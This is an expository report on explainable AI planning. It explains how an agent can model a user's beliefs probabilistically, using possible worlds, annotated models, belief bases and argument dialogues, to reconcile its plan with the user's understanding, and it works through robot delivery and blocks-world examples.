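# Building a Probabilistic Model of a Human User for Explainable Planning and Model Reconciliation

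## Why an agent that explains its plans needs a model of the user

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) lists self-driving cars, warehouse automation, air traffic control and search and rescue among the uses of automated planning. People who work alongside such systems often want to know why the system chose one plan over another. The field of explainable AI planning studies how to answer them.

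A good explanation depends on who is asking. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) gives the example of a physician, who explains a diagnosis one way to a patient and another way to a colleague. She can do this because she has a rough idea of what each of them already believes. An artificial agent similarly needs a human model, which is its estimate of what the user believes and, in some versions, prefers. The agent can only infer these beliefs and preferences from what the user says and does, so some researchers now represent the human model as a probability distribution.

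### Planning models and optimal plans

A planning model describes a task in enough detail for a program to compute plans from it. Sreedharan and colleagues use the standard form, a tuple $\mathcal{M} = \langle F, A, I, G, C \rangle$. Here $F$ is a set of basic facts that can be true or false, such as "the robot is at location 1". $A$ is the set of actions, $I$ the starting state, $G$ the goal, and $C$ a function that gives each action a cost. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false.

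A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if carrying it out from $I$ ends in a state where $G$ holds, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan has a lower cost. Optimality depends on the planning model, so adding one precondition to one action can make a different plan optimal. Two parties with slightly different planning models can therefore disagree about which plan is best even if both reason correctly.

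### The model reconciliation problem

Earlier planners justified their decisions in terms of their own planning models. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, called this a soliloquy. It may serve an expert debugging a system whose inner workings they know, but it fails people who understand the task differently from the system. Chakraborti and colleagues proposed that the agent should look for differences between the user's understanding and its own model, and tell the user about the ones that matter.

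The running example is Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, because otherwise it may topple. Its optimal plan for carrying a block from one location to another has four steps: pick up the block, tuck, move, and put the block down. Tucking also lowers the torso, so the plan needs no separate crouch. The user does not know that moving has these preconditions, so they expect a three-step plan and see the tuck as wasted effort. The robot can correct this with a single message saying that moving requires a tucked arm. Once the user takes that precondition into account, they can think of no shorter plan than the robot's.

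In general terms, the agent has a planning model $\mathcal{M}^R$, attributes a planning model $\mathcal{M}^H$ to the user, and has found a plan $\pi^*$ that is optimal in $\mathcal{M}^R$. Trouble arises when the plan costs more than the best plan in the user's model:

$$C(\pi^*, \mathcal{M}^R) = C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R} \quad \text{but} \quad C(\pi^*, \mathcal{M}^H) > C^*_{\mathcal{M}^H}$$

where $C^*$ stands for the cost of an optimal plan in the model named. An explanation is a set of changes to $\mathcal{M}^H$, every one of which brings it closer to $\mathcal{M}^R$. The explanation is complete if $\pi^*$ is optimal in the changed model, and the smallest complete explanation is the one that Chakraborti and colleagues mainly seek. They find it by search. The program starts from $\mathcal{M}^H$, makes one change at a time, and checks after each whether the plan has become optimal.

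The smallest explanation can stop working when the user learns more about the robot's model. Suppose the Fetch user later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, but still does not know that tucking lowers it. The plan now looks wrong again because it seems to lack a crouch. A minimally monotonic explanation is a stricter kind that no further true information about the robot's model can overturn. For Fetch, it contains two facts, that tucking lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso.

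How much the search shortens an explanation depends on the task. In four problems from Blocksworld, a standard test domain about stacking blocks, the two models differed in ten places and the smallest complete explanation had two or three items. In four logistics problems, it had four or five items out of a possible five. The search also takes much longer as the number of differences grows. On one Blocksworld problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and about 6,850 seconds with ten. No users took part in these tests. The experimenters made each "human" model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the robot's model, so the program's model of the user was guaranteed to be correct.

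Even then, several explanations may tie for smallest. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field, points to evidence that users value theoretically equivalent updates differently. Researchers have still applied the approach well beyond optimal plans. For example, Sarwar uses it to explain to a user why a planning problem has no solution.

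The procedure starts from $\mathcal{M}^H$, so an agent that gets this model wrong can give the wrong explanation. Suppose the Fetch example has the same robot and plan but a second user, who knows that the arm must be tucked and the torso lowered before the robot moves, but thinks that tucking affects only the arm. The plan looks unworkable to this user, not wasteful as it did to the first. The message that satisfied the first user contains nothing new for the second, who needs to hear that tucking also lowers the torso.

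### Three assumptions of the early work

Chakraborti and colleagues were open about the gap. They wrote that a robot does not get the user's model directly and will have to learn it, and then assumed that it was available anyway so that they could concentrate on generating explanations. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, set out three assumptions that work on the problem typically makes, often without stating them:

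1. The agent's model is correct.
2. The agent has access to the user's model, or to an approximation of it that it has built from past interactions.
3. Both models are deterministic, with no room for degrees of belief.

An agent with a probabilistic human model assigns a probability to each of many possible accounts of what the user believes, instead of assuming a single deterministic one. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) proposes learning those probabilities from conversation with the user, so the agent would also not need to know the user's model beforehand.

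These two steps can be taken separately. Vasileiou and colleagues take only the first. Their agent receives a weighted set of the user's beliefs as input, treats the weights as correct, and chooses an explanation under the remaining uncertainty about what the user thinks. Both steps still assume that the agent is right, which is open to separate objections.

Chakraborti and colleagues make another idealisation, which is that the user is as good at planning as the planner and so can find the optimal plan in whatever model they hold. Sreedharan and colleagues concede that people are not perfectly rational decision-makers, but add that studies have still found the resulting explanations useful in many scenarios. Using probabilities does not remove this idealisation, because the kind of distribution that Tang and colleagues use assumes that the user sees every logical consequence of their beliefs.

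The assumption on the list that researchers keep returning to is that the agent has access to the user's model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) rejects this as unrealistic for assistive robots, because it is cumbersome for people to set out everything they believe. It proposes a workflow that doesn't explicitly represent the user's beliefs. This is a fair challenge to the idea that an explaining agent needs a model of the user, and it seems strongest where the user and the robot can resolve a discrepancy on the spot. But an agent that has to choose one message from many before the user has objected to anything still has to guess what the user believes.

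To learn a model of a user, a system needs an identifiable person who can answer its questions, and sometimes there isn't one. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) deals with the reports that one worker leaves for the next. The next worker may still be unknown, and the system cannot question them before the report is due. The system therefore reconciles its sources into a single estimate of the state of the task and does not try to model the reader.

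### From a known user to an estimated one

The 2017 paper ends by suggesting that the agent might consider distributions over models and refine them through dialogue with the human. Work combining these two ideas came some years later. According to Tang and colleagues, two 2018 papers relaxed the assumption of a single known user model. One reconciled the agent with a set of possible user models, and the other estimated the user's model from the alternative plan the user had in mind. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) then replaced the two planning models with two knowledge bases (sets of logical formulas) and computed the smallest update after which the user's knowledge base entails the agent's decision. This made the method usable for decisions unrelated to planning.

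Later work used dialogue. In *On Model Reconciliation*, Dung and Son (2022) let a robot that does not know the user's model learn about it in rounds. The robot proposes a plan, the user replies with a better one or a reason why the plan cannot work, and the robot infers which fact the user is missing. In one of their examples, the exchange ends as soon as the user's best plan is as long as the robot's, although the user is still wrong about an action that never came up. Their method assumes perfect communication and truthful parties, so the robot treats every reply as true. In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023) widened the exchange to arguments and counterarguments on any subject that propositional logic can express. Their goal was for the user to understand the decision, even if the user still disagreed with it. Their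 agent starts without a predefined human model, but Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025) note in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* that this kind of work does not set out to estimate one. Their own two papers do estimate one, using the user's degree of confidence in the arguments in the dialogue to update a probability distribution. The 2024 paper introduces the method, and the 2025 paper adapts it to individual users under the name Persona.

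### Worlds, arguments and attacks

The word "model" has three senses in this literature, and the papers switch between them without warning. Planning researchers use it for the description of a task from which a planner computes plans; this report calls that a "planning model". Researchers who study explanation often use it for the agent's estimate of the user, here called a "human model". Logicians use it for an assignment of true or false to every basic statement, here called a "possible world". Tang and colleagues follow the logicians when they define a distribution over the "models" of a language, although they also write of "possible human models". A "candidate human model" is one definite hypothesis about the user's planning model or knowledge base. An agent can define a probability distribution over candidate human models or over possible worlds, and the two papers by Tang and her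 co-authors use possible worlds.

With $n$ basic statements there are $2^n$ possible worlds. A probability distribution gives each world a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The probability of a formula is the total for the worlds in which it is true:

$$P(\varphi) = \sum_{\omega \models \varphi} P(\omega)$$

Tang and colleagues illustrate this with two statements, $a$ and $b$. The world where both are true has probability 0.1, the world where only $a$ is true has 0.2, the world where only $b$ is true has 0.4, and the world where neither is true has 0.3. The probability of $a$ is therefore 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The formula "if $a$ then $b$" is false only in the world where $a$ is true and $b$ is false, so its probability is 1 - 0.2 = 0.8. In propositional logic, a conditional is true whenever its condition is false, which is looser than everyday usage.

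An argument is a pair $\langle \Phi, \varphi \rangle$ of premises and a claim. The premises must be consistent and entail the claim, and no smaller subset of them may entail it. Two arguments attack each other when their premises cannot all be true together, so attacks are always mutual. An argument holds in a world when all its premises are true there, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those worlds. This can be lower than the probability of the claim, because the claim may also be true in worlds where some of the premises are false.

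### The bridge example

A delivery robot takes a detour instead of its usual road over a bridge, and the user who is waiting for the delivery thinks that it has chosen badly. The example is a constructed one, not a case from the literature, but it has the same logical form as the abstract example that Tang and colleagues work through for Persona. It needs three basic statements:

- $c$: the bridge is closed.
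- $o$: there is a notice that the bridge has reopened.
- $d$: the detour is the best route.

The robot's argument, A1, goes from $c$ and "if $c$ then $d$" to $d$. The user's argument, A2, goes from $o$ and "if $o$ then not $d$" to not $d$. In symbols:

$$A_1 = \langle \{c,\; c \to d\},\; d \rangle \qquad A_2 = \langle \{o,\; o \to \neg d\},\; \neg d \rangle$$

Three statements give eight possible worlds.

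| World | $c$ (closed) | $o$ (notice) | $d$ (detour best) | Argument that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | true | true | true | A1 |
| $w_2$ | true | true | false | A2 |
| $w_3$ | true | false | true | A1 |
| $w_4$ | true | false | false | neither |
| $w_5$ | false | true | true | neither |
| $w_6$ | false | true | false | A2 |
| $w_7$ | false | false | true | neither |
| $w_8$ | false | false | false | neither |

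The premises of A1 are $c$ and a conditional that makes $d$ true whenever $c$ is, so they hold together only in $w_1$ and $w_3$, which differ only in whether there is a notice. The premises of A2 hold together only where $o$ is true and $d$ is false, which leaves $w_2$ and $w_6$. The two arguments attack each other because the premises of A1 entail $d$ and those of A2 entail its negation, so no world makes all four premises true. The statements $c$ and $o$ are compatible by themselves, since a bridge can be closed while an outdated notice lists it as open, as in $w_1$ and $w_2$. They conflict only when both conditionals are added.

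It helps to see what the older, deterministic method would do here. Suppose that the robot knows the user's knowledge base to be exactly $\{o,\; o \to \neg d\}$. In the logical version of the problem, as Vasileiou and colleagues define it, an explanation consists of formulas $\epsilon^+$ for the user to add and formulas $\epsilon^-$ for the user to give up, such that

$$(KB_h \cup \epsilon^+) \setminus \epsilon^- \models d$$

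where $KB_h$ is the user's knowledge base. The robot would tell the user $c$ and $c \to d$. The user would then have to give up either $o$ or $o \to \neg d$ to stay consistent, and either choice leads to $d$. In practice the two call for different conversations. In one the robot denies that there is a notice, and in the other it grants the notice and points out that it is out of date. A bare list of the user's beliefs does not settle which of them the user would part with more easily. Degrees of belief give the robot something to go on.

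Before the user has said anything, the robot in both papers by Tang and her co-authors would give each of the eight worlds a probability of 1/8. A1 and A2 would then each have a probability of 1/4, and $d$, which is true in four worlds, would have 1/2. Since A1 and A2 never hold in the same world, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If the robot comes to think that the user gives A2 a probability of 0.9, it must conclude that the user gives A1 at most 0.1, even if the user sounded confident about A1 a moment earlier.

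## Choosing what the probabilities range over

The robot in the bridge example spreads its probabilities over eight possible worlds. It could instead spread them over complete planning models, sets of beliefs or arguments. The choice determines which questions the robot can use the estimate to answer and how fast the estimate grows with the task. It also affects what a probability such as 0.5 means.

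### Planning models with uncertain parts

Often the agent knows most of what the user believes about a task and is unsure of a few details. *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) addresses this case. The later book by Sreedharan and colleagues describes the representation, called an annotated model, which is an ordinary planning model with extra entries marked as possible. These entries can be preconditions or effects of actions, facts about the starting state, or parts of the goal. The agent gives each possible entry $f$ a probability $p(f)$, its confidence that the user's model contains $f$.

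Settling every possible entry one way or the other produces one candidate human model, so $k$ possible entries give $2^k$ candidates. The probability of a candidate $M$ is a product over those entries:

$$P(M) = \prod_{f \in M} p(f) \times \prod_{f \notin M} \bigl(1 - p(f)\bigr)$$

Fetch, the robot that has to tuck its arm before driving, might be unsure whether its user knows that moving requires a tucked arm (probability 0.8), that moving requires a lowered torso (0.5), and that tucking lowers the torso (0.2). These three uncertainties give eight candidate user models. A user who knows both preconditions but not the effect of tucking has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32, and a user who knows none of the three facts has probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08. The robot's plan looks unworkable to the first user and wasteful to the second, so Fetch should expect the first complaint four times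 as often as the second.

In the book's example, a robot searches a damaged building on behalf of a commander who is outside. The robot is unsure what the commander believes about two passages, about the robot's ability to use its hands, and about whether clearing rubble requires them. These four uncertain points, each either true or false in the commander's model, give 16 candidate models.

The agent can sometimes check all the candidates at once. Sreedharan and colleagues construct two extreme models. The most permissive one includes every possible helpful effect, leaves out every possible precondition and harmful effect, and has the smallest goal. The strictest one does the reverse. If a plan is optimal in the permissive model and the robot can execute it in the strict one, the plan is optimal in all the candidates. This takes two checks, whether there are 16 candidates or a million. But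 the checks only test whether the plan looks right under every candidate, without using the probabilities, so they cannot show that a plan would look right to 95 per cent of likely users.

One weakness of the product formula is that it treats the uncertain entries as independent. Suppose half of Fetch's users have read the manual and know all three facts, while the other half know none of them. Each fact then has probability 0.5, and the formula gives each of the eight candidates 1/8. The six candidates that match no user together receive 75 per cent of the probability.

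### Sets of beliefs and possible worlds

An agent can avoid the independence assumption by giving a probability to each whole set of beliefs the user might hold. *Automated planning of simple persuasion dialogues* (Black, Coles and Bernardini, 2014) does this for a program that tries to convince a listener. In one example, the listener holds one of three belief sets, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the program asserts two of its beliefs together, it convinces the listener with probability 0.4. If it asserts one of them first, and adds the other only if the listener is still unconvinced, the probability rises to 0.8. A distribution over belief sets can thus help an agent decide what to say and in what order. It could also describe the Fetch users correctly, with 0.5 on the set containing all three facts and 0.5 on the empty set.

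The drawback is computation time. With eight beliefs available to assert, a planner took about 33 seconds to find the best sequence and another 38 to prove it was the best.

A belief set can leave a question undecided, so different sets can represent a user who believes that the bridge is closed, one who believes that it is open, and one who has no view. In a possible world, the bridge is either closed or open. Tang and colleagues assign probabilities to worlds, so they have to represent the lack of a view by dividing probability between worlds where the bridge is closed and worlds where it is open.

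In return, a distribution over worlds gives a probability for every formula in the language, including the probability of one statement given another. These conditional probabilities can determine which message the robot should send. Suppose the distribution gives $w_3$ (bridge closed, no notice, detour best) a probability of 0.4 and $w_6$ (bridge open, notice, detour not best) a probability of 0.6. Then $P(c) = 0.4$ and $P(d) = 0.4$, but $P(d \mid c) = 1$, so telling the user that the bridge is closed should convince them that the detour is best. Now suppose it gives $w_2$ and $w_5$ 0.4 each and $w_8$ the remaining 0.2. Again $P(c) = 0.4$ and $P(d) = 0.4$, but $P(d \mid c) = 0$, so the user would still reject the detour after learning of the closure. Separate probabilities for $c$ and $d$ would not distinguish the two cases.

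Tang and colleagues also assume that the agent and user share a fixed vocabulary. If the user is worried about the cost of the detour but no statement is about cost, no distribution over these worlds can represent that worry.

### Weighted formulas

Filling in a number for every world by hand soon becomes impractical. Vasileiou and colleagues start instead from a belief base, a list of formulas $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ with non-negative weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$. The weights determine a distribution over possible worlds:

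$$P(\omega) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\left( \sum_{i:\, \omega \models \phi_i} w_i \right)$$

The probability of a world $\omega$ is the exponential of the sum of the weights of the formulas that are true in it, divided by $Z$, the total of these exponentials over all worlds. Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The simplest case is a language with one statement, $o$, and a belief base containing only $o$ with weight $\ln 9$. The world where $o$ is true has a score of $e^{\ln 9} = 9$, and the world where it is false has a score of $e^0 = 1$. The scores sum to $Z = 10$, so $P(o) = 9/10 = 0.9$. When there is only one statement, its weight is the logarithm of its odds.

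This reading breaks down once formulas share statements. Add $d$ to the language and give the user's conditional, "if $o$ then not $d$", a weight of $\ln 4$:

| $o$ | $d$ | True formulas | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $o$ | 9 | 0.17 |
| true | false | $o$ and the conditional | 36 | 0.68 |
| false | true | the conditional | 4 | 0.08 |
| false | false | the conditional | 4 | 0.08 |

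The probability of $o$ is now 45/53, or about 0.85, although its weight has not changed. The conditional is automatically true in both worlds where $o$ is false, so its weight raises their scores. Anyone who sets weights by hand has to check the resulting probabilities, because a formula's weight alone doesn't determine its probability.

A belief base can represent a user whose beliefs conflict, because it can contain both a formula and its negation. Whichever has the larger weight is more probable. An infinite weight turns a formula into a hard constraint. In practice, Vasileiou and colleagues instead use a number one larger than the sum of the weights, which under the equation above makes a violation unlikely rather than impossible. They also note that log-linear models, which include belief bases, can represent any distribution that gives every world a positive probability. However, a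 short list of formulas can represent only some of these distributions, and the agent still needs a source for the weights.

### Belief in whole arguments

Many arguments that people use are hard to translate into logic. Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, work with arguments of one or two sentences, such as people post in online discussions, and leave them whole. They follow the epistemic approach to probabilistic argumentation, which Hunter and others developed. It defines a distribution over sets of arguments, and the belief in an argument $A$ is the total probability of the sets that contain it:

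$$P(A) = \sum_{X \,:\, A \in X} P(X)$$

Above 0.5 the person believes the argument to some degree, below 0.5 they disbelieve it, and at exactly 0.5 they do neither.

The two bridge arguments give four possible sets. Suppose the robot assigns 0.1 to the empty set, 0.3 to A1 alone, 0.2 to A2 alone, and 0.4 to both together. The belief in A1 is then 0.7 and the belief in A2 is 0.6. A distribution over possible worlds would rule this out, since the two figures add up to more than 1. Hadoux and colleagues deliberately allow it because they want to predict how people respond to persuasion, and they cite studies in which rules about which arguments a person ought to accept predicted this rather poorly.

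An agent that treats arguments as units cannot tell which part of an argument the user doubts. If the belief in A1 is 0.2, the user may doubt that the bridge is closed or that a closure makes the detour best. Tang and colleagues point out that a single rating from the user leaves the same ambiguity in a distribution over worlds, but that distribution can represent the answer if the agent asks a further question. Hosseini, Modgil and Rodrigues also object, in *Assigning Likelihoods to Interlocutors’ Beliefs and Arguments*, that people can combine their premises in new ways. In their example, a participant who has put forward three arguments has revealed enough to construct two more, which an agent that recorded only the three would fail to anticipate. They therefore attach likelihoods to premises and inference rules and use these to derive the likelihoods of arguments.

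### The user's doubt and the agent's doubt

Suppose the robot's model of the user gives the statement "the bridge is closed" a probability of 0.5. The user may have heard conflicting reports and be undecided, and the robot may know this. Or the user may be almost certain that the bridge is closed or almost certain that it is open, and the robot can't tell which. In that case the user's own probability is either 0.99 or 0.01, and the robot weights the two equally, which gives 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5.

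The two situations call for different explanations. For example, the robot might show the user a traffic report that is nine times as likely to appear if the bridge is closed as if it is open. If users reason by Bayes' rule, the report raises an undecided user's probability that the bridge is closed from 0.5 to 0.9. A user who started at 0.99 did not need the report, and one who started at 0.01 moves only to about 0.08 and still thinks the bridge is open. If the robot assumed that 0.5 always meant an undecided user, it would expect the report to persuade all of them.

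The robot should present its evidence to an undecided user. If the user has a firm opinion and the robot just doesn't know what it is, the robot should ask first. Depending on the answer, it should then either not discuss the bridge or find out why the user is so sure, perhaps because of the reopening notice. Asking the undecided user the same question would leave the robot's estimate at 0.5.

The literature often conflates these two kinds of doubt. Tang and colleagues' 2024 paper describes the distribution as the agent's uncertainty about what the user knows, while their 2025 paper describes the probability of an argument as how likely the user thinks it is to be true. Both papers then set the distribution's value for the argument equal to that probability. The result is best read as the agent's point estimate of the user's degrees of belief, with no measure of how accurate the estimate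 is. Vasileiou and colleagues cite both kinds of doubt as reasons for using a probabilistic human model, but their belief base also assigns only one probability to each formula. Annotated models and distributions over belief sets avoid the confusion by representing only the agent's doubt and assuming that the user has no partial beliefs.

Keeping the two apart requires a probability distribution over the user's probability. Hadoux and colleagues use a beta distribution for this, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, determine. Its mean and variance are

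$$\mu = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta} \qquad \nu = \frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 50$, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.05, which fits a user the agent knows to be undecided. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, the mean is also 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 0.46 and most of the probability lies close to 0 and 1. This fits a user with a firm opinion unknown to the agent. A separate distribution for each argument does not show whether people who believe one argument tend to believe another.

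### Where the estimate starts

Tang and colleagues describe their starting distribution, which gives every world the same probability, as agnosticism. However, it gives arguments with more independent premises lower probabilities. A1 starts at 0.25 and its claim $d$ at 0.5. Suppose the robot adds a premise $e$, that the detour is free of roadworks. The argument now runs from $c$, $e$ and "if $c$ and $e$ then $d$" to $d$. It holds only in worlds where all three premises are true, so it starts at 0.125. Each further independent premise halves this probability again. In effect, the agent starts with a user model in which more detailed arguments are less believable, without evidence that users find them so.

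The choice of vocabulary has a similar effect. If the bridge is closed whenever there are repairs, a flood or an accident, and the designer lists these as three separate statements instead of using $c$, the probability of a closure starts at 7/8 instead of 1/2. No starting point is neutral about everything. A uniform distribution over sets of arguments starts every argument at 0.5, however many premises it has, but it also gives a probability of 0.25 that the user accepts both A1 and A2, which attack each other.

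How much this matters depends on what the user later rates. Once the user rates A1, Tang and colleagues' update replaces the 0.25 with a value derived from the rating. But the starting probabilities still affect the agent's estimates for everything the user has not rated.

Evidence from earlier users can give a better starting estimate. Hosseini and colleagues estimate how likely a new person is to hold a belief from the groups that person belongs to. In their example, an agent has talked to 20 people at legal firms about a piece of technical legal information. All 10 lawyers knew it, as did 5 of the 7 paralegals and none of the 3 other people. The overall rate of 15/20, or 0.75, is a poor estimate for someone who is neither a lawyer nor a paralegal. Hosseini and colleagues therefore attribute each person's belief to the group that best explains it. Their estimates become 1 for lawyers, 0.71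 for paralegals and 0 for people known only to work at a legal firm.

These probabilities measure only the agent's uncertainty. Each of the seven paralegals either had the information or did not, so 0.71 does not mean that paralegals are 71 per cent confident. The values of 0 and 1 are too extreme to start from because they are based on only three and ten people, respectively. If the agent gives a possibility a probability of 0, neither conditioning on new evidence nor the update that Tang and colleagues use can raise it. One standard remedy is to add two imaginary people to each group, one with the belief and one without it. The estimates then become 11/12 for lawyers, 6/9 for paralegals and 1/5 for the rest.

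Group averages can also hide disagreement. Hadoux and colleagues asked people how much they believed an argument that everyone should contribute to university education because the whole economy benefits. A single beta distribution did not fit the answers, so they combined two. The first, with a weight of 0.85, has a broad peak around 0.5. The second, with a weight of 0.15, puts most of its probability near the extremes, more of it near 0 than near 1. The overall mean is about 0.46, which is a reasonable guess for someone in the larger group but misleading for someone with a strong opinion. Hadoux and colleagues suggest using existing information, such as a medical record, to match a new user to a subpopulation.

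An agent with no earlier users to learn from can do better than treating everything as possible. Sreedharan and colleagues doubt that a human model covering every describable possibility would lead to concise explanations. They suggest assuming that the user has an empty model or a simplified version of the robot's own, and add that such assumptions work better when the user can respond during the explanation. If the agent has data on which explanations satisfied similar people, it can learn to predict which ones will satisfy the user, without modeling anyone's beliefs. For a first conversation, a group estimate seems better when the belief depends on a role and the agent has met enough people in that role. Otherwise, the uniform distribution has the advantage of ruling nothing out.

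### Too many worlds

Twenty statements give 1,048,576 possible worlds, and 30 give more than a billion. At eight bytes per probability, the distribution takes up about 8 megabytes for 20 statements and more than 8 gigabytes for 30. The update that Tang and colleagues use also changes the probability of nearly every world after each argument. A belief base with 20 weighted formulas is much shorter, but calculating $Z$ directly still means adding up a score for every world.

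Tang and colleagues report short running times. Persona took about 0.6 seconds per participant for each setting of its two personal parameters, and a method of Hunter's that estimates beliefs in arguments directly took 0.003 seconds. But participants ranked only four perspectives, each standing for a possible world, so these times are weak evidence of how long a task with 20 statements would take, since 20 statements can produce about a million worlds. Size also limits what researchers can check, because no participant could rank that many worlds.

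The agent can save space by factoring the distribution, which means storing it as several smaller ones. If all 20 statements are independent, 20 numbers are enough. If they fall into four independent groups of five, each group has 32 worlds, and the agent stores 128 numbers in total. A Bayesian network is more flexible because it records which statements depend directly on which others. Factoring gives wrong probabilities when it leaves out a real dependence. In the two earlier cases, where $c$ and $d$ both had probability 0.4, treating them as independent would give $P(d \mid c) = 0.4$ for both users, when the correct values are 1 and 0. The agent could no longer work out which user to tell about the closure.

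Another way is to keep only a few worlds or belief sets that seem plausible. This preserves the connections within each one but gives everything outside the list a probability of zero. Black and colleagues have to assume that the listener's actual beliefs are among the sets their program considers. If they aren't, more conversation does not help, because the program can only shift probability from one wrong hypothesis to another. An agent could reserve a small probability for "none of these", which would let it notice when none of its hypotheses fit, but it still couldn't predict what such a user believes.

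The best representation therefore depends on what the agent has to find out and which losses it can accept.

| Task | Suitable representation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a plan when a few preconditions or effects are in doubt | Planning model with uncertain parts | Treats the uncertain parts as independent; the user has no doubts |
| Choose what to assert, and in what order, to a listener with definite but unknown beliefs | Distribution over belief sets | The true set must be on the list; planning is slow |
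| Estimate belief in statements and in the premises of arguments | Distribution over possible worlds | Doubles with each statement; merges the user's doubt with the agent's |
| Describe beliefs of different strengths, including conflicting ones | Belief base | Weights are hard to set and interpret |
| Predict reactions to arguments in everyday language | Degrees of belief in whole arguments | Does not show which premise the user doubts |
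| Tell an undecided user from one whose opinion is unknown | Beta distribution for each argument | Omits connections between arguments |

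## Gathering evidence through an exchange of arguments

Suppose the delivery robot shows its route on a map, and the user drags the line back over the bridge. The robot can infer that the user does not think the detour is best, which rules out the four worlds where $d$ is true. If the other four stay equally probable, the closure and the notice each still have a probability of 0.5, so the robot has learned nothing about why the user disagrees.

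A questionnaire could include a direct question about the closure, but its designer has to think of every relevant question in advance. In a dialogue, the user can bring up the reopening notice without being asked, for example by saying that the bridge isn't closed, because there is a notice that it has reopened. Formally, this argument is $\langle \{o,\; o \to \neg c\},\; \neg c \rangle$. If the robot assumes the user believes what they say, only $w_6$ is left, where the bridge is open, the notice exists and the detour is not best. The robot then knows which premise of A1 the user rejects and why.

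Some objections are less informative. The user's argument A2 holds both in $w_6$, where the bridge is open, and in $w_2$, where it is closed but the user rejects the inference from the closure to the detour. A2 gives the user's reason without identifying the premise it counts against, so the robot has to ask.

The agent's evidence is a dialogue trace, the ordered record of the arguments that both sides put forward, with any confidence values attached. Tang and colleagues define it in their 2025 paper as a sequence of arguments that attack each other, in which nobody may repeat an argument. A trace defined this way can't record that a user agrees with the agent for a different reason. If a user thinks the detour is best because it passes the pharmacy, that argument never enters the trace because it doesn't attack any other argument.

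### What each side knows and wants

Most work on formal dialogue uses a classification by the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe. It sorts dialogues by their starting situation and the participants' goals (Aberdein, 2020, *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice*). Three of the types matter most for explanation.

| Type | Starting situation | What the participants want | In the bridge example |
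|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | They hold different opinions | Each wants to convince the other | The user defends the bridge and the robot defends the detour |
| Information-seeking | One lacks information that the other seems to have | One wants to obtain it | The user asks why the robot chose the detour |
| Inquiry | Neither knows the answer | Both want to prove or disprove something | They check together whether the notice is current |

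*Interrogating the Black Box* (2021) points out that information-seeking dialogue is the only asymmetric type in the classification. An explanation has this asymmetry in both directions, because the user lacks information about the plan and the robot lacks information about the user.

The type of dialogue affects what the agent may infer from it. In a persuasion dialogue, people have a motive to use the argument most likely to win, which may not be the one that convinced them, and to hide weak points. According to *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (2024), a participant in a persuasion dialogue also cannot attack their own argument, whereas inquiry should allow this because it aims to find the truth. A user who notices a flaw in their own argument would therefore have no formal way to say so in a persuasion dialogue, and the agent would overestimate their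 confidence.

Real conversations change type as they go. The user's question about the detour can turn into a dispute over the notice and then into a joint check of the traffic reports. Aberdein notes that such shifts can be productive but cause trouble if a participant misses them. If the user says "maybe the notice is old" as a suggestion to investigate, a robot that is still trying to win the dispute will record it as a concession. The survey *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024) describes one remedy, in which a separate control layer selects the type of dialogue and manages the transitions.

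### Proposals and responses

Dung and Son's protocol deals with disagreements about plans. It assumes perfect communication, truthful parties and a shared vocabulary. It also assumes that the robot does not know the user's planning model, and that the two talk only about how actions work and which facts are true.

In each round the robot sends a proposal, which consists of its optimal plan and a list of changes to the user's model. The list is empty in the opening proposal. The user can respond in four ways:

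- accept the plan as optimal once they have made the changes;
- reject some of the changes as redundant, because their model already agrees with the robot's on those points;
- object that the plan cannot work, naming the action that fails, the step at which it fails and the fact responsible;
- offer a cheaper plan.

The robot can use an objection to a particular step to infer how the user's model differs from its own. Suppose the user says that the robot cannot lift block B at the third step because something is still on top of it. If the robot's model also requires B to be clear, the user must be missing an effect of an earlier action or a fact about the starting state. If the robot's model has no such requirement, the user believes in a precondition that does not exist.

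A lower-cost plan suggested by the user is harder to interpret. The robot runs it in its own model and finds the step that fails, but the user may not know that step's precondition, may think an earlier action satisfies it, or may be wrong about the starting state. The robot queues the possible explanations and tries those with the fewest changes first.

In a short blocks-world example, block A sits on block B, and the goal is to put B on A. The robot proposes four steps: lift A off B, put A down, pick up B, and stack B on A. The user replies with a one-step plan, to stack B on A, because they don't know that the robot must be holding a block before it can stack it. The robot explains this precondition. The user then proposes two steps, to pick up B and stack it on A, and the robot explains that it can only pick up a block with nothing on top. The user's best plan now also has four steps,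 so they accept the robot's plan.

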